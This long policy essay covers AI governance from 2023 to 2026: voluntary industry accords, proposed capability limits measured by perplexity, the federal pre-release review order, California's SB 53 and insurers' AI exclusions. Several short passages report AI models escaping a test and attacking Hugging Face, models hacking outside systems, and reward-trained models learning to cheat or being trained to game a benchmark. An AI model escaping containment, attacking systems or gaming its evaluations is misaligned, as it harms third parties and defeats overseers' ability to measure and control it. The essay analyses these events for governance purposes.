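Public fear helped bring companies into talks on governing AI risk in both 2023 and 2026. In the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT made AI widely discussed, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman and Amodei, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The lunch in September 2026 was meant to address Americans' fears about AI, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). By then, real accidents had happened. Basu recounts that during Altman's speech that day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter covered the accord alongside the launch of Team Human,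 a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI down (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

Some of the anger was about data centres, which had provoked opposition from both parties in towns across the country. Trump said the executives had agreed to respond with more money for local schools or steps to reduce energy costs, and he predicted that data centres would become "very popular". For companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on construction, a president who defends their building sites is worth a good deal more than the cost of a board committee. Nobody has reported an explicit trade, but a convener should notice that the lunch dealt with a problem the companies wanted solved as well as one the public did.

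The prospect of regulation gave companies a much stronger motive to sign in 2023 than in 2026. In 2023 Congress was holding hearings, Altman had told senators that the government should license the most powerful models, and the EU was negotiating its AI Act. When the White House announced the pledges, it said it was also preparing an executive order, and a company that signed could hope to influence what the order required. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) confirms that the order built on the commitments. In 2026 the threat of regulation was faint. Hours before the lunch, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI's development or support calls for "guardrails". The companies may still have feared a later Congress, or the states.

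The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, suspects another kind of coercion. In a piece on the voluntary review of frontier models that Trump created in June, it argued that his administration had punished Anthropic with export controls after a contract dispute, and that this implicitly threatened every other developer. It said a programme is voluntary "in name only" when the government punishes companies that do not comply. If that is right, an invitation to sign something in front of the president is hard to refuse. Nadella and Bezos did come to the lunch without their companies signing, so at least two very large suppliers to the government thought they could refuse safely, but smaller companies might not think so.

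Rivals' signatures influence companies mostly after a first group has signed. In 2023 seven companies signed in July and eight more in September. Apple signed in July 2024, a month after announcing its first large set of generative AI features for the iPhone. By then most of the established companies in that market had signed, and staying out would have been more conspicuous than joining. The accord's organisers created the same pressure at a single meal, where each executive could see who else was going to sign.

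The British and South Korean governments issued the invitation at Seoul, and the leading developers had a further reason to accept. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published safety frameworks of the kind the text called for, Google DeepMind only days before. They gave up little by signing, and their competitors would now have to do the same work. Conveners can use this self-interest, since companies that already take a precaution are often glad to see it become a condition for everyone else.

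### Can a text written by its signers change what they do?

Critics of the accord object that no company will draft a rule that would hurt it. Rugaber and colleagues report that the signers were already taking some of the listed steps in some form, or had already promised to. Outside testing, for example, had been in the White House pledges since 2023. In the example of six companies and a costly precaution, a pledge adds no safety if the companies that sign it already take the precaution. Zuckerberg's own description supports the critics. He called it "an accord that the whole industry could come to", which means even the least willing company had to find it acceptable.

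Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it was crucial for the companies' intentions to match the public interest, and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center went further, saying that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm, because the public suffers the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions. On this view, the companies had captured the accord from its first draft.

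The objection is only partly right about the content. The signers were taking only some of the steps, and the six start from different places. Neither the 2023 commitments nor the Seoul text mentioned an independent board committee. A written promise is also useful when a company already does what it promises, because stopping quietly is then harder when money is short or a rival is ahead.

Defenders of the accord mostly point to the steps expected to follow it. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered. Zuckerberg said that it was not meant to be the only thing the companies would ever do. The accord provides for regular meetings on new standards, and within 65 days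 of the signing the companies had tightened it by adding five deadlines to a text that had no timeline.

So far, however, they have tightened the timetable but not the duties. The December dates set when a company must hire an auditor, but not what the auditor must be allowed to see or who will read the result. The 2023 commitments are also a discouraging precedent. They were supposed to last until regulation covered the same issues, and they led to an executive order within months, but when Trump revoked it in 2025, only the companies' original promises were left. The defenders will have a strong case if the six companies now agree on a date for the first audit reports and on one set of minimum standards, and the critics will have one if the next meetings produce only more roadmaps.

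The convener does not have to wait for that evidence. Before anyone signs, it can privately ask each company what it would have to start doing under the draft, by what date and at what cost. If every company says it would change nothing, the draft only describes current practice. It may still be worth signing as a floor, but nobody should present it as a new precaution. It also helps if someone other than a signer writes the draft. Zuckerberg's authorship sped up the accord but may have lost it two signatures.

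### Disputing the yardstick before the deal

None of the four pledges limits how capable a model may become. On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on such limits, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Altman had already said, on the day of the accord, that pacing OpenAI's progress included "sometimes not training a model", and a day before the accord the company had halted the release of a new model over safety concerns.

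A limit needs a unit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A tester runs the model through a passage and records the probability that it gave to each actual word before seeing it. For a passage of N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If the model gives every correct word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it were guessing at random among four words. If the probability is one in two, the perplexity is 2. A perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better.

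Perplexity has several advantages as the basis for a limit in an agreement. Developers can measure it with little extra computation while a model is still in training, which is when a limit would have to apply. The parties don't have to agree on a list of important tasks or write an exam that will be too easy for next year's models. People can also be tested on predicting the next word, which gives a human score for comparison.

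Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Developers usually do this after the model has learned to predict text. It can make a model a far better programmer or hacker without improving its predictions at all, so a company that had reached the perplexity limit could keep making its model more capable this way.

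A company could easily game the test by training a model to predict the test passages badly while keeping all its other skills. Even honest companies could get different scores for equally good predictions, because models split text into pieces called tokens, and each developer splits it differently. Suppose two models both give a passage a total probability of 2^−500. One splits it into 200 tokens and has a perplexity per token of 2^2.5, or about 5.7. The other splits it into 250 and has a perplexity of 2^2, or 4. Measuring per character would remove this difference, and an outside body could keep the test passages secret, but neither step would help with reinforcement learning.

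Arms control has met the same problem. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships that each leading power could keep, but not the number of cruisers. The powers built fewer battleships and began to compete in cruisers, many just under the treaty's size limit for that class. The treaty still saved a great deal of money and steel, which is an argument for accepting an imperfect measure. With AI, the kind of development that an agreement doesn't measure might be more dangerous than the kind it does, since a model rewarded for results can learn to cheat to get them.

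Outsiders will find it hard to judge motives in a dispute like this. A company that gets more of its progress from reinforcement learning would lose less under a perplexity limit, so each side's technical opinion could also be a commercial one. Kaplan's reply looks more like an attempt to improve the proposal than to block it, because Anthropic disclosed numbers that its rivals can use and argued against a limit that companies could get around. But a company that wanted no limit could raise the same objections and keep finding faults in every new measure.

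Companies could first agree that a developer must stop at some level until it has shown that its safeguards are adequate, and decide later how to measure that level. A neutral group could then test several measures on the same models and recommend a combination, such as perplexity and the length of task that a model can complete. If reaching the limit on any one measure were enough to stop a company, it would gain much less by moving effort from one kind of training to another. The drawback is that there would be more false alarms, and some companies would stop for models that were not dangerous.

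Even with a better yardstick, companies would still have an incentive to refuse a capability limit. A company that skips an audit saves the cost of the audit, but one that ignores a capability limit while its rivals respect it could take their customers as well. Nearly all the leading developers would therefore need to agree to the limit, and competition law may restrict what rivals can promise one another about their products. OpenAI and Anthropic could start with the regular meetings on standards that the accord commits them to hold with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers are not part of those meetings.

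## Bringing in regulators and legislators

The six companies could sign the White House accord quickly because each needed only its own consent. An official who wants to join a shared risk framework usually needs a law that permits it, staff who understand AI models, information that only the companies hold, and a reason for acting that can be defended against political attack. A convener who can supply some of these has a better chance of getting a regulator or legislator to take part.

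### What officials need

An agency can act only within its legal powers, so a convener should find out early which power an official would use. Since August 2026 the US government has had a framework for reviewing frontier models before release. The government has named no statute that authorises the review, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the non-profit Protect Democracy filed in court to obtain the framework's text. A voluntary programme can run on a weak legal basis while companies cooperate, but if one stops, the agency has little power to compel it.

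Government agencies have few technical staff because AI companies pay far more. The US centre that tests frontier models gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). An agency without its own experts has to accept a company's interpretation of test results.

An incident in July 2026 showed that officials depend on companies for information. OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, later reconstructed the attack from about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' actions. They could do this only because OpenAI had invited them in. A regulator with no agreement with OpenAI and no power to demand such records would have had to wait for the published reports.

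Officials also need political cover, a public justification that protects them if voters, opponents or their own superiors object. A framework's wording can help provide it. The Trump administration had promised to remove AI rules, so it presented its review of frontier models as voluntary and narrow. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes the administration as saying, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

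### What officials can offer in return

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a company from liability if it does specified things. A company will hesitate to build its reporting system around a safe harbour that may not last. In July 2026 the US government launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which AI developers and other companies coordinate finding and repairing software vulnerabilities. Companies worry that sharing this information will get them sued. A 2015 law protects them from such lawsuits and exempts the sharing from competition law. An official admitted at the launch that without these protections "this effort is fundamentally challenged". They had already lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and were due to expire again on September 30, 2026.

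A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under supervision while a regulator relaxes some of the usual rules. In January 2026 Utah allowed the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions using an AI system, with doctors checking the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. The company can sell a service that state law would otherwise block, and the state can learn how often the system makes mistakes before writing a permanent rule.

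Legislators can give companies a reason to follow a voluntary standard by recognising it in law, which means treating compliance with it as evidence that a company has met a legal duty. For example, under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that discovers a violation through its own internal review has a defence if it substantially follows NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or a similar one.

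Regulators can also promise to be lenient for a time with companies that are trying to comply. The EU's AI Office told signers of the code of practice for general-purpose AI that it would treat them as acting in good faith during the first year, even if they had not yet fully implemented the code.

These offers cost the treasury little, but they may harm other people. A safe harbour can take away an injured person's right to sue, and a sandbox exposes patients to risks that the ordinary rules were meant to prevent. Participants in the RAND panel that Saunders-Medina summarises wanted safe harbours to encourage compliance with governance standards. An official who gives the same protection to any company that signs a pledge gets much less in return.

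### The order of June 2, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could apparently find security flaws in the world's software, and limited access to a small group of partners, including large technology companies and banks. O'Brien reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the danger. A law-firm note on Mondaq also lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber among the models that changed the administration's mind. The threat to banks made it politically easier for officials to act, which years of more general warnings had not done.

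A May draft of an executive order would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before its developer released it to other partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. Their case was reasonable because developers were releasing frontier models every few weeks or months, so a model held for 90 days might be out of date when customers got it. Trump was due to sign the draft on May 21 but cancelled the ceremony hours before, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead".

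He signed a revised version on June 2 without a ceremony. Under the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as the order is called, a developer that chooses to take part goes through three steps:

1. The developer asks whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities.
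2. The government gets access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules that protect the developer's secrets.
3. The developer releases the model to "trusted partners", which it has chosen together with the government, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

O'Brien describes the 30 days as a review before public release. In the order, however, they come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer than a month. The order also bars reading these provisions as authorising a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

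| Party | What it gained | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| The government | Early access to the most capable models, the decision on which models count, and a part in choosing their first users | 60 of the draft's 90 days, and any use of the order as a basis for licensing |
| Frontier developers | A shorter review, protection for their secrets, and the right to refuse | The 14-day limit that some had wanted and, if they take part, sole control over who gets a model first |
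| Opponents of regulation, such as Sacks | A delay of 12 days and a shorter review | Their hope of stopping the review altogether |

Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter period a "minor win" for the industry but thought the order was otherwise much the same as the drafts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Cooksey also noted a lingering fear that the voluntary system would become mandatory, which some advocates wanted. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the order and asked Congress to make its protections compulsory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

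### How voluntary is the review?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive based on export controls. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. According to Protect Democracy, the government had never before used this power to control access to an AI model. The government first let trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Protect Democracy also alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its most advanced models to partners that the government had vetted.

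On the day of the signing, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute had warned that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic. The directive came from a different department under a different power, so it doesn't confirm his warning about the order. But it did prompt the Center for American Progress to charge that such a programme is voluntary "in name only".

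Officials finished the detailed framework by their August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Companies at a White House meeting agreed to it, Fortune (2026) reports, but the administration did not publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes some of its contents, based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. The framework applies only to closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks, and it defines neither condition clearly. During the review, the government would keep models in high-security environments and log who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were close to release, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves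 less time to fix problems.

### A public partner that changes with the administration

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023. Three months later the institute launched a consortium of more than 200 members to help develop methods for testing AI and managing its risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta joined, as did universities and civil society groups. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release.

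The institute survived under Trump, but with a different purpose. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent consortium members a revised agreement that dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and gave priority to reducing "ideological bias". That June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it to work on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to assess foreign models. A university that had joined to work on fairness now had much less reason to take part, while a developer that wanted help testing for dangerous cyber skills was barely affected.

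The testing agreements lasted better than the original mission. CAISI renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it signed others with Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Microsoft accepted government testing four months before it declined to sign the White House accord, which is further evidence that it did not object to outside scrutiny in general.

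As far as is publicly known, all five agreements are still in force, but outsiders can no longer tell how much testing takes place under them. ABC News reports that the centre hired and fired a director within days in April, that the next one resigned after a few months, and that there has been no permanent director since. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began to ask why. It also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House will soften the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

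An election can change a public partner. A convener can limit the damage by involving a second body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and by asking companies to publish the main test results themselves if the government does not. A statute would offer stronger protection than an agreement, because an administration cannot repeal a law on its own.

### How outsiders press officials

Twenty-eight organisations signed the September 9, 2026 letter asking Trump to publish the review framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort. The signers included Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. This mix, which Gold (2026) emphasises in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, made the group hard for the White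 House to dismiss as partisan.

The signers asked the government to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that it might need to withhold some parts. They argued that secrecy would erode public trust and put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. They also said Congress needed to see the framework to write good law, which gave legislators their own reason to press for publication. They sent copies of their request to the leaders of both parties in Congress.

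Protect Democracy sued for the framework, which the White House had not published. California state senator Josh Becker supported the suit in *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators asked the administration in October about the industry's influence on the text. On October 30 the government told Protect Democracy that it would release none of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

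One of the government's grounds was a national security exemption that applies only to classified material. This is hard to reconcile with what a White House official told reporters in August while defending the decision to keep the unclassified framework private.

The lawsuit has still produced more information than the letter, because the government had to list what it was withholding. The list includes the framework, which is seven pages long, and 28 messages sent to AI companies between late June and mid-September that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a model. Outsiders can therefore be fairly sure that the government and some companies were using at least this part of the system.

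A letter can show officials that a demand has broad support, but they can ignore it. Outsiders do better if they combine a letter with a procedure that requires an answer, such as a records request, a lawsuit or a question from a congressional committee with the power to subpoena. Committees may soon become more useful, since Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Democrats take over the majority in January. The coalition in that article is Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, so parts of the industry are also pressing for a federal standard.

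### How California passed SB 53

California's legislators needed two attempts to pass a law on frontier AI. In 2024 they approved SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, commission outside audits and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

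Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, a system for reporting incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener revised his new bill, SB 53, to follow it. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had joined certain federal or European frameworks, and several industry groups remained opposed. The legislature passed the bill, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

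The law requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and must not punish employees who warn of serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. That is little for companies that raise tens of billions, so they may worry more about the embarrassment of a public case than about the fine.

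Wiener gave up the audits and the shutdown requirement to get a bill that the governor could sign after vetoing the first one. An expert report gave the governor political cover. Most of the leading developers had already promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks, so they could hardly argue that a legal duty to do so was impossible to meet. SB 53 is one of the better examples of a law that a voluntary commitment made easier to pass. It also kept the main weakness of the Seoul text, which is that each company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

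### The danger of capture and the danger of staying away

Officials who depend on companies for information may end up writing the rules those companies want. Three of the largest developers commented on the draft of the federal review framework, while the administration left out most smaller ones. The administration may go further with the White House accord. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards.

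The evidence that companies captured the review framework is mixed. The framework mainly burdens the most advanced closed models, which are the main products of the three companies that commented, and it explicitly excludes released open models. But those companies, unlike their smaller rivals, know what the government will ask for. Without the drafts and the companies' comments, outsiders cannot tell whether officials corrected technical mistakes or made substantive concessions.

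Officials who keep their distance from companies face a different problem, which is judging whether companies' objections are sound. Colorado's legislature passed a broad law on AI discrimination in May 2024, less than a month after the bill was introduced. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it, and they postponed it in 2025, before it took effect. Companies had lobbied hard for the delay, so it is not clear how much of the law was unworkable and how much companies simply disliked. Longer consultation before the vote would have helped legislators tell the difference.

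Officials can get technical advice with less risk of capture if they consult companies whose interests conflict and publish each draft along with the comments on it. A small open-source developer, for example, has a strong incentive to point out a rule that only a large company could afford to follow. Officials also need a few experts of their own who can check what the companies tell them. For the 90-day review, such experts could have asked how long the necessary tests take, since neither the government's figure of 90 days nor the industry's 14 settles that question.

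## Bringing in insurers

An insurer that would have to pay for an AI failure has its own reason to check a company's safety claims. It can charge careless customers more and make precautions a condition of cover, as cyber insurers do when they require two-factor authentication for staff logins. It can also inspect a customer's systems, and refuse to sell a policy or pay a claim.

Refusing to insure an activity can work almost like banning it. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of Iranian oil. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off tankers carrying Iranian crude from liability insurance. Nearly all major oil terminals require that insurance, so most shipowners stopped carrying Iranian oil, and the country's exports plummeted.

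Insurers have also helped to write safety rules. In 1896 American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association, which drafts model fire codes. The codes are binding only where a state or city adopts them. Most places do, because insurers grade communities on how strictly they enforce the codes and set prices accordingly. Since 1959, car insurers have funded an institute whose crash-test ratings influence how manufacturers design cars. Hundreds of millions of drivers could not have organised that research themselves. An insurer with a large share of the market saves money whenever any of its customers takes care, so it has less reason than they do to free ride.

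Insurance can also make people less careful, because someone else will pay for the damage. Insurers limit this problem, called moral hazard, by leaving the customer to pay the first part of any loss. The riskiest customers also tend to buy the most cover, which raises the price and drives safer customers away. Insurers limit this second problem, called adverse selection, by asking questions and inspecting before they sell. Both remedies depend on the insurer being able to tell a careful customer from a careless one.

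### Why insurers are holding back

Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so they covered AI losses by default. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this "silent AI" with the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when insurers found that ordinary property and liability policies covered hacking losses that nobody had priced.

Insurers usually judge whether they can cover a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in 1982. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) assesses generative AI against all nine. The Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies, published it in October 2025.

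| Criterion | What an insurer needs | The difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Errors may be systematic, and few tools exist to check |
| Maximum possible loss (failed) | A worst case it can afford | One failure could disrupt many businesses at once |
| Average loss (failed) | Typical claims of a manageable size | Misinformation, fines and lost reputation can be very costly |
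| Frequency | Enough losses to estimate a rate | There is little data yet, though more should come in a few years |
| Information (failed) | To know roughly what the customer knows | Insurers struggle to verify the risks or how a business manages them |
| Premiums | A price that covers the risk and that customers can pay | Uncertainty pushes up prices, which hurts small firms most |
| Limits | To offer enough cover to be useful | Insurers hesitate to promise large sums |
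| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Some AI output is harmful or biased |
| Legality | Settled law | Copyright, liability and AI rules are still changing |

The Geneva Association (2026) highlights the three failures in its summary. Jia and colleagues call such ratings subjective and offer theirs as a basis for discussion. They also find that older AI, built for narrow tasks such as sorting or forecasting, meets the criteria fairly well. A convener may therefore find an insurer for a tool that reads X-rays long before finding one for a general-purpose agent.

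CSIS illustrates how widely losses vary with an airline chatbot's mistake that cost 812 Canadian dollars, a $25 million deepfake fraud and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. But an insurer would cover bad advice, fraud and copyright claims under separate policies, and the average loss under each might be more predictable than these examples suggest.

The lack of information is harder to fix. In a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London market, the market's trade association found that insurers collected little data on how their customers used AI. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, which made sense for security but also kept insurers from judging what the model could do.

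Businesses already want insurance for AI risks. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who make or influence insurance decisions at companies in China, France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. More than 90% wanted cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Jia and colleagues were surprised by the second figure and advise caution about it. People also tend to promise more in a survey than they later spend. The companies that used AI most, or had suffered severe failures, were the keenest to buy, as an insurer worried about adverse selection would expect.

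### The exclusions of 2025 and 2026

Instead of pricing AI risk, many insurers have sought permission to remove it with an exclusion, wording that takes a kind of loss out of a policy. Most American insurers build their general liability policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which insurers could use from January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, sets out what each removes:

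- **CG 40 47:** bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation.
- **CG 40 48:** only personal and advertising injury.
- **CG 35 08:** bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work.

All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which ISO defines as a trained system able to create "content or responses". Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted vision system that passes an entire run of defective goods, producing thousands of identical claims. Courts will have to settle questions such as whether a pass or fail verdict counts as a "response". The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed much broader wording that would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company could lose its cover because an opponent's lawyer mentioned AI in a complaint.

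More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. By April, state insurance commissioners, who must approve such changes, had granted more than 80% of the requests from subsidiaries of large insurers, as the technology publication The Information first reported. Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion, and AIG said it had no plans to use its own. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 exclusion records in force in August. That is few in a country with millions of businesses, but insurers selling under state-approved terms offered no product to replace the lost cover.

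Many companies may not know whether their insurance covers AI. More than 60% of the medium-sized and large firms in the Geneva Association's survey believed they already had cover for generative AI. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) warns brokers that most of their clients have not checked. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

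AI companies have kept operating with very little insurance. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks in 2025, and Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. This differs from the situation of many businesses, for which CSIS argues that an activity without insurance is effectively prohibited. An oil tanker, for example, needs proof of cover to dock. If AI companies go ahead uninsured, insurers that exclude AI risks lose their influence over them, because an insurer that will never pay for an AI accident has no reason to inspect a company's AI.

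### When one failure hits every policy

Suppose an insurer sells a thousand policies, each with a 1% chance in any year of a $1 million loss. It expects to pay for ten losses, or $10 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical year strays from the average, is

$1 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $3.1 million.

The total will exceed $20 million in fewer than two years out of a thousand, so $20 million on hand is nearly always enough.

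Now suppose all thousand customers use the same AI model and only a fault in that model can cause the loss. The expected total is still $10 million, but the insurer now has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. These are correlated losses, which hit many policyholders at once because they share a cause. Selling more policies increases the possible loss, to $4 billion with four thousand customers.

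The insurer must keep enough money available for the bad year, and investors want to be paid for putting it at risk. If they want 5% a year (an invented figure), and leaving aside the insurer's expenses, the two cases look like this:

| | Independent losses | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation | $3.1 million | $99.5 million |
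| Money to keep available | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Annual cost of that money | $1 million | $50 million |
| Premium needed per policy | $11,000 | $60,000 |

Each customer has to pay more than five times as much in the second case, despite being no more likely to suffer a loss. The $60,000 premium is 6% of the sum insured. Drawing on conversations with insurers, Trout (2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*) expects them to charge 6–10% to cover a frontier developer against catastrophes, compared with 0.05–0.5% for a typical cyber policy.

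AI losses are partly independent of one another, because many failures come from how one company set up its system. But one provider's error can also affect many companies at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said that insurers cannot afford one provider's mistake turning into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

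The same example shows why discounts seldom cover the cost of safety measures. If a control cuts the chance of a loss from 1% to 0.6%, the expected loss on a policy falls from $10,000 to $6,000, so the insurer can offer a discount of about $4,000 a year. That would pay for a few days of a skilled engineer's time, but a serious programme of testing and monitoring costs far more. The discount is no larger when losses share a cause, because the insurer must still be ready to pay $1 billion.

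A control that stops customers from failing together is worth much more. Customers might use models from different providers, for example, or install updates on different days so that a faulty one does not reach everyone at once. If the control made their losses independent, the premium could fall from $60,000 to $11,000. No company can get this saving alone, because the other 999 would still share the same cause of failure, so an insurer would have to require the control of most of its customers.

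Making a precaution a condition of cover tends to work better than offering a discount for it. A company that needs insurance to win a contract may spend $50,000 on a required precaution, though it would never spend that much to save $4,000 on its premium.

### When insurance makes companies safer

Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. Trout first explains why companies are careless without insurance. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so one with $1 billion in assets that risks causing $10 billion in harm has little financial reason to think about the other $9 billion. Companies rush to compete, and rivals can copy safety research that one company paid for. Founders tend to be overconfident, and whoever builds a dangerous system fastest is likely to be the one who most underestimates the danger. An insurer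 can correct some of this by charging now for harm that might come later.

For insurers to do this well, several conditions should hold:

- The customers are few and large, so that inspecting each one is worth the cost.
- The possible losses are huge, so that the insurer cannot afford to wait for claims to teach it about the risk.
- The law makes companies pay for harm whether or not they were negligent. Otherwise it may be cheaper to hire lawyers, or to keep the industry's standard of care low, than to prevent accidents.
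- The insurer specialises in the industry and is preferably a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers.
- The insurer has few competitors, so that a rival cannot offer a lower price to customers it has just made safer.

Trout cites studies of pollution insurance that broadly fit this pattern. Cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies more careless, while cover for disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have made them more careful.

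Trout concludes that insurance could make frontier AI much safer but is unlikely to unless the law requires it. A law that made thousands of companies buy policies of about $100 million, with many exclusions, would achieve little. A better law would require only a few frontier developers to buy cover, of $2 billion or more each, and only for specified catastrophes. It would forbid insurers to exclude weapons of mass destruction or the failure of critical infrastructure. It would also bar developers from using a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive has no independent reason to resist its parent.

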